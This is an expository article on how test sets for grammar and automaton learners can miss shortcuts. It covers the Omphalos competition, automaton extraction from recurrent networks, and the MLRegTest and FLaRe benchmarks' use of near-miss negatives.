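Clark reports that the original test sets were too small and made the problems too easy. The organisers therefore produced larger ones that included strings from regular approximations of the target grammars. A regular approximation of a context-free language is a regular language that resembles it, often one that contains all its strings and some others. Strings from the approximation tend to have the right local structure, because a finite automaton can keep track of which symbols may follow which. But a finite automaton cannot keep track of dependencies that require unlimited memory, so many of the strings violate those dependencies. *The Omphalos Context-Free Grammar Learning Competition* (Starkie, Coste and van Zaanen, 2004), the organisers' conference paper, cites Mark-Jan Nederhof's work on computing such approximations.

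For n a's followed by n b's, one regular approximation is "some a's, then some b's". It generates aab, which is not a member because the counts differ. A classifier that uses pairs accepts aab because its pairs, aa and ab, both occur in the member aabb, and because it starts with a and ends with b, like every member. A classifier that uses 4-grams and marks the ends of strings would reject aab, since no member ends in aab, but it would accept aaabb. A classifier that uses any fixed length k accepts every string of at least k a's followed by at least k b's, so the approximation can always generate a non-member that the classifier accepts.

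Drawing negatives from the approximation changes a test most when the classifier is wrong about few random strings. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 a's and b's. Only 19 of them consist of some a's followed by some b's, and the one with ten of each is a member. The pair classifier is wrong about the other 18, which are 0.0017% of the 1,048,575 non-members. If the tester draws the negatives from the approximation, the classifier is wrong about all of them.

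Strings from the approximation are not enough by themselves, though. They all consist of some a's followed by some b's, so a program can classify them correctly just by checking that the counts are equal. That program would wrongly accept abab and ba. Random strings would catch this error, because about 18% of random strings of length 20 have equal counts, and almost all of those are in the wrong order. The larger Omphalos sets included strings from the approximations among other data, which is a better design than using either kind alone. The negative examples for this language in *Formal and Empirical Grammatical Inference*, by Heinz, de la Higuera and van Zaanen, similarly include both aab and abab.

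A tester can also make deceptive negatives by editing members, as the later FLaRe benchmark does. An approximation can produce strings that look right locally but are many edits from any member. For example, a string of fifteen a's followed by five b's contains only permitted pairs, but it takes five replacements to balance the counts without changing the length. The tester still has to parse strings drawn from an approximation, because some of them will be members.

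### Clark's winning entry

Clark tried to recover the grammars themselves, using only the positive training strings. The method looks for constituents, which are substrings generated by a single symbol of the grammar, as ab and aabb are generated by S in the example above. It first selects frequent substrings, then applies two further tests.

One uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For each candidate substring, Clark recorded the symbol just before it and the symbol just after it at every occurrence. If p(l, r) is the share of occurrences with l before and r after, and p(l) and p(r) are the shares for each side separately, the score is

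MI = Σ p(l, r) log [p(l, r) / (p(l) p(r))],

with the sum over all pairs l and r. The score is zero when the two neighbours are independent. It tends to be high for a constituent that appears in several rules, since each rule surrounds it with different symbols. In problem 4, for example, the substring qgmt was a constituent. One rule placed it between n and r, while another put k before it and a different constituent after it, so the letter on its left helped to predict the letter on its right.

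The other test is whether substrings can replace each other. If two training strings are identical except that one has u where the other has v, then u and v may come from the same grammar symbol. Clark linked such substrings into groups and replaced the members of a promising group with a new symbol, which added to the grammar. Clark then repeated the process on the shortened strings.

Replacing a substring wherever it occurs is safe only if the substring is always a constituent. Clark illustrates the danger with the biblical line "All we like sheep have gone astray", in which "we like sheep" is not a clause, though it could be one elsewhere. A slower version of the program therefore replaced a substring only where another training string justified it. Clark argues that randomly generated grammars with large alphabets are likely to have the property that makes unrestricted replacement safe.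 Only one of the two grammars that Clark eventually identified had this property.

Clark also tried using negative examples, where they were available, to stop the grammars from becoming too general, but found that they were never useful. This fits the way the organisers made them, since a random string that even a badly overgeneral grammar rejects cannot help a learner correct the grammar or a tester detect the error.

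Clark solved all six small test sets attempted, but only two of the large ones during the contest. The Omphalos results page shows that these were problems 2 and 4, which supplied only positive training strings. The organisers had decided that success on any large test set would outrank success on any small one, so solving problem 4 won the competition. Afterwards they checked Clark's two grammars and found that each generated exactly the same language as its target. This was much stronger evidence than the labels, but such a check is not always possible because, as Heinz and colleagues point out, no general procedure can decide whether two context-free grammars generate the same language. But Clark's grammars differed from the originals only in minor details.

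On the other four problems, if Clark submitted the same grammars to both tests, four incorrect grammars had each labelled every string in its small test set correctly. These were attempts to learn the grammar, not n-gram classifiers, so the small sets failed to detect ordinary mistakes as well as shortcuts.

### What a perfect score rules out

Requiring every label to be right strongly protects against shortcuts that make occasional mistakes. If a rule accepts all the positives and wrongly accepts a share q of the negatives, its chance of getting all M independently drawn negatives right is (1 − q)ᴹ. The combined bracket rule from the first section accepts 3.1% of random non-members. With 500 negatives, its chance of a perfect score is about one in six million, even though its expected accuracy on a balanced test is 98.5%.

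But the pair classifier for n a's followed by n b's accepts only 0.0017% of random non-members of length 20, so it has a 99.1% chance of a perfect score when 500 of them serve as the negatives. Strict scoring can expose the shortcut only if the test set contains a string on which the shortcut fails, but one such string is enough. Replacing a single random negative with a non-member from the approximation guarantees that the pair classifier fails under strict scoring. In a test of 1,000 strings scored by accuracy, the same replacement would lower its score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

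Larger test sets and better negative examples still leave some wrong rules undetected. If the test strings have a maximum length, a large enough finite automaton can label them all correctly, as with the starlings' short sequences.

Withholding partial feedback prevented another kind of cheating. If the web form had reported how many labels were right, a competitor could have changed one label at a time and kept each change that raised the total. This would have recovered the correct labels for N test strings in at most N + 1 submissions, without learning anything about the language. A yes or no reveals far less, but repeated attempts could still help. Ten submissions a day from the opening to the close on 1 October come to about 2,300, enough to try all 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways of labelling eleven doubtful strings. Clark considered repeated guesses an advantage of the contest and describes modifying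 a grammar and testing it at each step until it succeeded. Clark also adjusted the program's settings for each problem size and switched between its two versions by hand. The match with the hidden grammars shows that the two wins were not lucky labellings, but Clark's interventions make the wins weaker evidence that the program could have found those grammars unaided.

The strict criterion also gave no credit for a nearly correct grammar. The training data sometimes left the grammar undetermined. If one part of a rule always appeared in the training strings as the same substring, Clark could not tell whether the rule required that substring or allowed alternatives, and had to guess. A grammar with one such wrong guess failed, just as an n-gram classifier did. Many researchers downloaded the data but only a few submitted solutions, and Clark says that the field generally considered the contest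 too difficult. A later contest on learning finite automata, announced in AfLaT's *The ZULU Competition*, calculated a score from the submitted labels and counted a machine as reasonable if it misclassified fewer than 30% of strings. Counting brackets would meet that threshold on the twenty-bracket test with random negatives, where its error rate is 8.1%.

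## Recurrent networks with perfect test scores and wrong rules

The Omphalos organisers could check Clark's work because Clark had written down grammars. A trained neural network is a large collection of weights that nobody can compare directly with a grammar, so a test score is often the only evidence of the rule it follows. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted finite automata from trained recurrent networks and in the process found short strings that some of the networks misclassified. Three of these networks had scored 100% on both their training and test sets, and one of the three accepted `25.net` as an e-mail address.

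### Learning an automaton from queries

The extraction relies on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a regular language through two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed finite automaton recognises exactly that language. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

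L* identifies the states it needs by comparing how strings can continue. Two strings can share a state if adding the same ending to both always gives the same answer. For parity, L* starts with the empty string, which is a non-member, and then adds each symbol. The string 0 is also a non-member, so for now it shares a state with the empty string. The string 1 is a member, so it needs a second state. Then 10 gets the same answer as 1, and 11 the same as the empty string, so every transition leads to a known state. L* can therefore propose the correct automaton after five membership queries. For a harder language, the first proposal is usually wrong, and L* uses the counterexample to find an ending that separates two strings it had grouped together.

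Angluin proved that L* finds the smallest correct automaton if the target language is regular and the teacher answers membership and equivalence queries correctly. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a machine-checked proof of this result.

Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher, so L* was learning the network's own language, whether or not that was the intended one. Membership queries are easy, since one only has to run the string through the network. Equivalence queries are hard because the network's memory is a list of real numbers and can take infinitely many values. Weiss and colleagues answered them approximately, as follows:

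1. Divide the space of possible memory values into regions and treat each region as one state. This gives a second, rough automaton for the network.
2. Explore the two automata together, shortest strings first. If the network and the proposed automaton disagree on a string, return it as a counterexample.
3. If two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton, take an ending after which the proposed automaton would give them different answers. Run both extended strings through the network. If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton on either, return that string as a counterexample.
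4. If the network agrees on both, it treats the two original strings differently, so the region was too large. Split it and start exploring again.
5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the proposed automaton.

Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement, because the network has classified the string. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because a coarse division into regions can miss differences.

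A counterexample is a string that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, or the reverse, so exactly one of them matches the intended rule on that string. The tester applies the rule to the string to find out which. Early in an extraction, the automaton is usually wrong.

### Nine brackets deep

In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a similar design with fewer gates) to recognise strings of lowercase letters and round brackets in which the brackets balance. Each network trained on about 44,700 strings, with the balanced strings nested up to 11 deep. Both reached 100% accuracy on their training sets.

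No finite automaton can capture this language fully, but L* can approximate it to increasing depths. The table lists the counterexamples for the GRU and how many seconds each search took. The right-hand columns are for a simpler teacher that only tried random strings, up to 1,000 of each length.

| Query | Search through the network's states | Seconds | Random strings | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
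| 1 | `))` | 1.1 | `))` | 0.4 |
| 2 | `(())` | 1.2 | `(()i)ma` | 32.6 |
| 3 | `((()))` | 2.1 | none found | |
| 4 to 8 | one level deeper each time | 3.1 to 9.2 | | |
| 9 | `((((((((v())))))))` | 10.7 | | |

The first eight counterexamples corrected the automaton, which by then handled brackets nested eight deep. The ninth revealed an error in the GRU, which had accepted a string with nine opening brackets and eight closing ones. The nine searches took about 42 seconds in total. Random sampling found only two counterexamples within its 400-second limit, and neither was an error by the network.

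The training set contained members nested more deeply than this string, so the error was not a failure to generalise to greater depth. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data. They report no such error for the LSTM, but extraction from it timed out after a counterexample nested nine deep, so the absence of a reported error isn't evidence that the LSTM had learned the rule.

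Before extracting anything, Weiss and colleagues had also required each network to score at least 99.9% on uniformly random strings of up to 28 symbols. That check is weak for this language because only two of the alphabet's 28 symbols are brackets, so a random string of length 28 contains two brackets on average. An automaton that handles nesting two deep and rejects anything deeper is wrong only about balanced strings nested at least three deep. About 1% of random strings of length 28 have exactly six brackets, and one in 64 of those has them in the order `((()))`. Strings with more brackets add very little, so the automaton would score about 99.98%. The random teacher got stuck on the GRU at depth two for the same reason: random strings rarely contain deeper balanced nesting.

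### Addresses, digits and lists

The other cases used a stronger test set, generated in the same way as the training set and split evenly between members and non-members. For e-mail addresses, the intended rule required letters or digits, then `@`, more letters or digits, and an ending such as `.com`, `.net` or `.co.uk`. An LSTM scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found that it accepted `25.net` (after 1.60 seconds), `5x.nem` (2.34 seconds) and `2hs.net` (3.56 seconds), none of which contains an `@`. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

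The printed rule also requires an address to begin with a letter, yet the paper lists `0@m.com`, which begins with a digit, as a member. The training rule may therefore have differed slightly from the printed one, but the three errors are errors under either version.

No simple feature accounts for the network's errors. It correctly rejected `9s.not` and `0ch.nom`, which look much like `5x.nem`, a string it wrongly accepted. The last complete automaton that L* produced had 134 states, but it predicted the network's answers on the training set little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

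The clearest example is a language whose strings contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with lowercase letters anywhere among them. An LSTM again scored 100% on both sets (20,000 and 2,000 strings), and L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. The search continued for another 85 seconds, then rejected the automaton because the network accepted `aca11`. Since the automaton was correct, any disagreement was the network's error. The network also accepted `blw11` but rejected `dnm11`, although the letters should make no difference and all three strings lack the digits 2 to 5.

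In a third language of simple lists such as `[0,F]`, a GRU with perfect scores accepted `[0,F`, even though the closing bracket was missing.

As in Omphalos, a network with a perfect score can still make rare errors, even on strings from the test's own generator. The search can't show how common errors are, because it returns the shortest counterexample available, and short strings may be untypical. The e-mail generator, as described, joined two sequences of two to eight characters and added an ending, so its shortest addresses had nine characters, three more than `25.net`.

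Some networks did learn the right rule. Weiss and colleagues recovered the intended automaton from all seven networks they trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages. For randomly generated automata of five or ten states, extraction produced exactly the target language in 36 of 54 cases. They call perfect scores with wrong rules "annoyingly frequent" but give no overall count.

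### How the negatives were made

Random negatives can't be the whole explanation, because Weiss and colleagues used them for only some of the languages in their 2018 paper. When random sampling produced enough members, as with most of the small regular languages, they drew strings uniformly and labelled them. For languages such as brackets and e-mail addresses, where random sampling rarely produces interesting members, they wrote programs to generate members and made negatives by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters.

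For the bracket networks, the paper mentions only these edited members, which made up 43% of the GRU's training set and 36% of the LSTM's. The journal version, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* (2022), describes the negatives for brackets and e-mail addresses as a mix of edited members and random strings, but neither version gives the proportions. For the ordered digits and the lists, the 2018 paper doesn't specify how the negatives were made, though its general policy suggests editing.

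The bracket and e-mail networks had seen near misses in training and still misclassified strings close to members of the language. The bracket string that the GRU got wrong needs only one more closing bracket to be a member. Many of the networks trained on random strings learned their languages correctly, but that doesn't make random negatives better, because those languages were much simpler. In some of them, such as parity, random strings also offer very little that a network could use as a shortcut.

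The number of edits, up to nine, also affects how hard a negative string is to reject. Moving one bracket leaves the counts equal and can break only the nesting, which tests whether the network has learned the nesting rule. Nine edits usually damage a string in several places, and a network can reject it by detecting any one of them. Weiss and colleagues don't report how often they made each number of edits, so the number of hard negatives is unknown.

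The sampling of positives may also have contributed. The e-mail generator chose uniformly among `.com`, `.net` and every ending of the form `.co.xy`. If that means all 678 endings were equally likely, only about 30 of the 20,000 positives ended in `.net`, the ending of two of the three misclassified strings. If it means the three types were equally likely, thousands of positives ended in `.net`, and a shortage of them can't explain the errors.

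In another experiment in the extended version, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of bracket, using only correctly nested examples. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave each symbol, and the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.01. The network accepted `[([a]])`, which has the right number of each bracket but closes them in the wrong order. The result depends partly on the threshold, but poor negative examples can't have caused it, because the training data had none.

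Weiss and colleagues never trained the same network on the same language with different kinds of negative examples, so their results can't show how much any kind helps. The results do show that networks could fail to learn the intended rule even when the negatives included edited strings from the language. They don't establish that the networks exploited a generator artefact, because nobody identified a feature that explains the errors. A later benchmark measures average accuracy on near misses across 1,800 languages, whereas Weiss and colleagues showed only that some misclassified strings exist.

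### Searching newer models

Later researchers have used the same idea to look for errors more directly. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses L* to search for inputs that violate a stated property, and reports finding misclassified strings faster than random sampling does. It often finds whole families of them, because a loop in the automaton shows which part of a string can be repeated. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the network as a black box and use the automaton learned so far to choose test strings. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, work from recorded runs and need no further queries to the network, so they don't search for new counterexamples. Their method can also handle inputs that don't come from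 a finite alphabet.

Transformers lack the step-by-step memory that Weiss and colleagues divided into regions. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracts an automaton from that network. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object that such an automaton follows the recurrent network's states. They instead divide up the transformer's own activations just before its output.

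Adriaensen and Maene also found a scoring method that can give a perfect score to a transformer that has learned the wrong language. The network predicts which symbols may come next at each position, and "sequence accuracy" is the share of strings in the language for which it allows every symbol and the ending. A network that allowed every symbol and an ending at every position would score 100%, because the measure doesn't penalise accepting too much.

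Even extracting the correct automaton from a network is limited evidence that the network follows the intended rule. Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers on a task in which symbols move a marker left or right along three squares and the transformer has to say where the marker is. They extracted exactly the intended automaton from all three, but the transformers' average accuracy was 95% near the end of 100-symbol strings. The automaton matched the transformers' behaviour on the inputs the search had explored, and the errors occurred further along the strings.

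The choice of queries can hide much larger errors. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) examines an extension of L* that learns grammars for nested languages. The algorithm queries the network only on correctly nested strings and records all others as rejected. It therefore cannot distinguish a program that accepts every string from a perfect recogniser of balanced brackets.

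da Silva and Yovine applied the method to a small transformer trained on balanced brackets, and the extracted grammar was exactly right. They then changed the policy so that badly nested strings also went to the network. It accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such queries, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. The 79% is not an error rate for random strings, because each wrong acceptance led the learner to explore further, and different queries could contain the same string. But a grammar that looked perfect had come from a network that accepted thousands of queries it should have rejected.

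## Random and near-miss test strings across 1,800 languages

*MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) provides 1,800 regular languages and a standard set of difficult test strings, which can be used to measure how often networks make errors like those Weiss and colleagues found. The researchers trained 21,600 small networks on these languages and tested each one on random strings and near misses from the language it had learned. At the lengths used in training, average accuracy was 94.4% on random strings and 78.1% on near misses.

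### Languages and tests

The languages belong to 16 classes, which differ in what a learner has to keep track of. In the simplest class, the strictly local languages, a string is a member if it contains no substring from a finite forbidden list. A learner can check this by sliding a fixed-width window along the string. Other classes require certain substrings, restrict the order of letters that may be far apart, or require the learner to count substrings up to some limit. In the periodic class, Zp, the learner has to count in cycles, as it does for parity. The alphabets have 4, 16 or 64 letters, and the smallest automaton for each language has between 2 and 613 states.

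The largest training set for each language has 50,000 members and 50,000 non-members, with lengths from 20 to 29. Within each class, every string of a given length is equally likely. Two smaller training sets, of 10,000 and 1,000 strings, are drawn from the large one. Van der Poel and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer on each set, which gives 1,800 × 3 × 4 = 21,600 networks.

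Each network then took four tests, two on strings of 20 to 29 letters and two on strings of 31 to 50. For each length range, one test used random members and non-members of the language, and the other (the "adversarial" test) used pairs of a member and a non-member one edit apart. To make the pairs, the generator combines an automaton for members of the chosen length with one for non-members, using a third machine that links strings one edit apart. Every path through the combined machine gives a valid pair, and the generator draws paths uniformly.

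This procedure affects which members appear in the test, as well as which non-members. If the rule requires a certain substring, a string that contains it in two separate places is still a member after any single edit, so it can't be paired with a non-member one edit away. Both halves of the adversarial test come from what van der Poel and colleagues call the "border" of the language.

A classifier that gives both strings in a pair the same answer gets exactly one right. If it gets a share c of the pairs entirely right and a share w entirely wrong, its accuracy is

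½ + (c − w) / 2.

An accuracy of 78.1% therefore means that c is 56.2 percentage points higher than w. Since c and w can't add up to more than 1, the networks got both strings right in between 56% and 78% of the short pairs.

### Near misses cost more than length

Average accuracy was 94.4% on short random strings, 88.8% on long random strings, 78.1% on short near-miss pairs and 73.4% on long ones. Accuracy was 15 to 16 points lower on near misses than on random strings, and about 5 points lower on long strings than on short ones. The error rate doubled from 5.6% on short random strings to 11.2% on long ones, and rose to 21.9% on short near misses.

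| Network | Short random | Long random | Short near-miss | Long near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

(The overall averages give each class of language equal weight, however many languages it has. The network averages seem to use a different weighting, which would explain why the overall 94.4% is lower than all four figures in the first column.)

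The GRU did best on every test, although it had the fewest weights, about 13,000 to 15,000 compared with the transformer's 1.1 million. Its score fell by only one point on longer random strings, but by 12 to 13 points on near misses. A researcher who tested only the longer strings might conclude that the GRU had learned the rules, so length generalisation is a poor substitute for near-miss tests.

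Van der Poel and colleagues chose each network's settings, such as its learning rate and number of layers, by comparing accuracy on random validation strings from 32 of the languages, so other settings might have done better on near misses.

Two classes, Zp and piecewise testable, depart from the general pattern, with lower accuracy on long random strings than on short near misses. In Zp, random strings already test counting well when the alphabet is small, as with parity, so near misses should add little difficulty. With 64 letters, however, about 95% of random 20-letter strings with an even number of a's have none, so the rule "accept if there are no a's" would score 97.7% on a random test of that language and about 87% on pairs that differ by one replaced letter. The small drop in accuracy from near misses in Zp doesn't mean that the networks mastered it, since its average accuracy over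 all four tests, 77.0%, was the lowest of any class. The argument about counting doesn't explain the piecewise testable exception, where the rules concern which letters occur before which others at any distance.

### How a count can score 99.8% and 50%

One of the benchmark's languages consists of all strings over a 64-letter alphabet that contain `aaaa`. The rule "accept if there are at least three a's anywhere in the string" accepts every member. Only 0.36% of random 20-letter strings have three or more a's, so the rule also rejects 99.6% of random non-members of that length and scores 99.8% overall. At length 50 it still scores 97.8%.

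The rule scores exactly 50% on the near-miss pairs because it accepts both strings in each pair. The member has at least four a's, and one edit can remove only one of them, so the non-member still has at least three, which is enough for the rule to accept it.

This rule's accuracy falls by two points on longer strings and by about fifty on near misses, a more extreme version of the networks' pattern. With a four-letter alphabet, the same rule would be almost useless, because about 91% of random 20-letter strings would have at least three a's. This may partly explain why the networks found languages with larger alphabets easier, averaging 85.6% accuracy for 64 letters and 81.2% for four. But those averages combine all four tests, so it's unclear whether the advantage came from the random strings.

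### Artefacts in the sampling and in the choice of languages

van der Poel and colleagues noticed an artefact in the members themselves while building the data. The source was a random walk through the language's automaton, the method that let a rule score 55% on parity from the last symbol alone. They tried it with the language of strings over 64 letters that contain `aa`, choosing uniformly among the transitions that could still lead to a member of the desired length. At any particular position, a random walk produces `aa` with a probability of only 1/4,096, so it usually reaches the last two letters without having done so. Only one continuation then remains, and the walk has to finish with `aa`.

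For strings of length 20, about 98.1% of the members generated this way end in `aa`, compared with 5.4% of members drawn uniformly. No non-member ends in `aa`. The rule "accept if the string ends in `aa`" therefore scores 99.0% on the generated strings, and would score 52.7% if the members were drawn uniformly.

To fix this leak, the tester has to correct how they sample the members. Near-miss negatives would not fix it. If the tester edited the generated members to make non-members, none of those could end in `aa` either, and the rule would still score 99.0%.

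Butoi and colleagues describe a correction in which the program counts the accepting paths that lead onwards from each state and chooses transitions in proportion to those counts. For example, the strings of length three over the letters a and b that contain `aa` are `aaa`, `aab` and `baa`. Choosing the first letter with equal probabilities gives `baa` half the time and the others a quarter of the time each. Because two of the three strings begin with a, the corrected program starts with a two thirds of the time, and all three strings are equally likely.

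The final version of MLRegTest uses this correction. Soubki and Heinz (2023) used an earlier release in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* and report that its strings came from uniform choices among transitions. They left out the languages with 64 letters because of a fault in the data, probably caused by software changing the encoding of accented letters. An earlier version of the *MLRegTest* paper (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives lower scores on all four tests: 90.0% and 86.2% on short and long random strings, and 67.9% and 65.9% on near misses. Several things changed between the versions, so the improvement cannot be credited to the sampling alone.

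The other artefact concerns the languages a benchmark includes. Van der Poel and colleagues chose theirs by hand, but they also tested generating automata at random. They included each possible transition with probability ½ and made each state accepting with probability ½, using up to 20 states and 10 letters. On average, 87.57% of the resulting languages were strictly local, meaning that a sliding window of fixed length is enough to recognise them. This is probably because these automata can be in several states at once, and with so many transitions, the set of possible states soon depends only on the last few letters.

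An n-gram classifier like those in the Omphalos contest can recognise any strictly local language exactly, if its n-grams are long enough and it has seen all the permitted ones. Checking local fragments is the intended rule for such a language, not a shortcut. Near misses would not reveal a problem, since the learner would have learned most of the languages, but its average score would not be evidence about regular languages in general.

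*Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (Avcu, Shibata and Heinz, 2017) classifies even a well-known test language, the grammar from Reber's 1967 experiment, as strictly local with a window of three. Knowing every permitted three-letter fragment of that language, including those at the beginnings and ends of strings, is enough to know the whole language.

### Shortcut or missing evidence?

van der Poel and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on random strings does not imply correct generalisation. The near-miss scores establish that much, because a network that misclassifies a fifth of the border strings isn't following the intended rule. Why it isn't is harder to say. The training strings were all random, so perhaps they contained too little information about the border for any learner to find it.

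That information can be scarce for the `aaaa` language. Of the 50,000 non-members in its largest training set, about 330 should have three or more a's, enough to show that the simple count is wrong. But only about a dozen contradict a stricter shortcut, "accept if some four neighbouring letters include three a's", and the smallest training set, with 500 non-members, usually has none that do. When it has none, a network could use this rule to classify every training string correctly and still score 50% on the near-miss pairs.

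In that case the network has a shortcut because the evidence against it is missing, so the two explanations are compatible. It is more useful to ask whether the training set contradicts the rule the network learned. If it does, the network failed to use available evidence.

Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on what the learner assumes. A program that assumed membership required some particular four-letter substring could find `aaaa` from a few members, with no negative examples. Van der Poel and colleagues note that such specialised learners exist for most of their classes. These learners need relatively few examples, but someone has to specify the kind of rule in advance.

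One way to check the evidence is to give the same training set to an algorithm with a known guarantee. RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) starts with an automaton in which training strings share a path until they differ. It then tries to merge pairs of states, working outwards from the start state, and rejects any merge that would make a state both accepting and rejecting. If the training set contains a characteristic set of examples, RPNI is guaranteed to find the smallest correct automaton.

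Avcu and colleagues used RPNI in this way on six languages, each with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings. It recovered the exact automaton from 10 of the 18 sets. One of these languages has four letters and forbids strings that start with b, end with a, or contain `aa` or `bb`. With 100,000 training strings, RPNI was perfect, but no type or size of recurrent network averaged more than 72.3%, even on random test strings. Stopping training early raised the best average to 88.5%. Missing evidence can't explain the networks' failures, though they could have come from poor training instead of a shortcut.

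Soubki and Heinz ran RPNI and two related algorithms, EDSM and ALERGIA, on 1,140 of the MLRegTest languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% on short random strings but 53.9% on short near misses, barely above chance. They inferred that even the largest training sets lacked characteristic sets, perhaps because every string had at least 20 letters. RPNI makes its first merges near the start of the automaton, where labels from short strings would block wrong merges.

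To test this idea, Soubki and Heinz added between 675 and 950 strings of 1 to 19 letters to each training set. The next table gives average accuracies over the four tests.

| Training set | RPNI | EDSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 long strings | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| 1,000 long strings plus short ones | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| 100,000 long strings | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| 100,000 long strings plus short ones | 79.6% | 81.1% |

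Both algorithms did better when trained on fewer than 2,000 strings that included short ones than on 100,000 long ones. This supports the view that the original training sets were missing something important, at least for these algorithms.

RPNI's results are a limited guide to what the neural networks can learn. When RPNI succeeds, the training set must contain enough evidence to identify the language, but when it fails, other learners may still have enough. On the largest training sets for the same 1,140 languages, the GRUs in the earlier release averaged 83.7%, compared with RPNI's 65.0%, so the GRUs learned more from the same strings.

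A shortage of evidence alone also cannot explain the differences between the networks. All four types trained on identical strings, yet in the final version the GRU scored 84.5% on short near misses and the simple recurrent network 71.4%. On one parity language with 16 letters, the GRU reached 99.96% on long near misses after training on 1,000 random strings, while the transformer scored 80.92% and the LSTM and the simple recurrent network were at chance. The GRU may have a built-in tendency to learn the right rule when the training strings fit several.

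The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to retrain the same networks with near misses in place of some of the random strings, keeping the training set the same size. If accuracy on new near misses rose to match accuracy on random strings, missing evidence in the original training data would be the likely cause. If a network still failed on the near misses it had trained on, the problem would lie in the network or its training. Soubki and Heinz proposed a similar experiment, retraining the networks with short strings added, but left it for future work. The later FLaRe benchmark includes edited negatives in its training data.

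But neither experiment would identify a shortcut, which requires showing that a particular feature predicts the errors. In the `aaaa` language, a tester could compare non-members with three scattered a's to non-members with three a's close together. A network that counts would accept both kinds, while one using the stricter shortcut would accept only the second. The accuracies van der Poel and colleagues report don't distinguish between accepting both strings in a pair and rejecting both, so they don't even show whether the networks' rules were too loose or too strict.

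The benchmark's main challenge is still open. In Stony Brook University's *How Much Does AI Really Understand* (2026), Heinz says it would be "a truly remarkable accomplishment" for any system trained on the smallest training sets to do well across all the languages.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the choice of training negatives matters. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained language models on science questions with three kinds of false answer: other options for the same question, answers to different questions from the same set, and answers from unrelated tests. All three helped, but the first kind, which was the most plausible, helped most.

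Training on near misses can also leave gaps. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) trains transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. For each pair of eight-bit numbers, the generator supplies the correct nine-bit sum and all nine versions with one bit flipped, so the data never include a sum with two wrong bits. Because nine tenths of the examples are negative, a network that rejected everything would score 90%, compared with 50% on MLRegTest's balanced pairs.

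## The FLaRe benchmark and negatives made by editing members

The MLRegTest networks were trained only on random strings, so their errors on near misses may have come from having too few examples to learn from. FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), the benchmark that Butoi and colleagues released with their paper, includes near misses in both the training and test sets, generated by randomly editing members of the language. Some networks still failed, and in several languages their scores were close to what a program would get by checking only the format of a string.

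### How the generator works

For each language, the tester supplies a program that samples members and a program that decides whether a string is a member. The generator then produces each example as follows:

1. Choose the label, positive or negative, with equal probability.
2. For a positive example, choose a length at random and sample a member of that length.
3. For a negative example, propose a string in one of two ways, with equal probability. Either choose a length and fill it with random symbols, or sample a member and edit it.
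4. To edit a member, draw the number of edits from a geometric distribution: one edit with probability ½, two with probability ¼, three with probability ⅛, and so on. For each edit, choose at random whether to insert, replace or delete a symbol, and choose the position and any new symbol at random too.
5. Check whether the proposed string is a member. If it is, discard it and return to step 3.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav made up to nine edits to each member string to make negatives. FLaRe sets no maximum, but only one in 512 of its edited strings gets more than nine edits.

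For regular languages, step 2 extends a method from *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026). The sampler precomputes the probability of each move for every automaton state and number of remaining symbols, so it doesn't run out of symbols and have to force an ending, as the early MLRegTest sampler did with `aa`.

One of the languages, Cycle Navigation, describes moves around a ring of five squares numbered 0 to 4. Each move is a step right (`>`), a step left (`<`) or a stay (`=`). A member is a sequence of moves that starts at square 0, followed by the number of the square where it ends. For example, `>>=<>2` is a member because the moves lead to squares 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2.

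Suppose the generator draws this member and makes two edits. It first replaces `=` with `>`, which gives `>>><>2`, and then deletes `<`, which gives `>>>>2`. The moves now end on square 4, so the string is a non-member and the generator keeps it. If the second edit had instead deleted one of the first three `>` symbols, the result would have been `>><>2`. Those moves end on square 2, so the membership check would have rejected the string.

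### Eighteen languages

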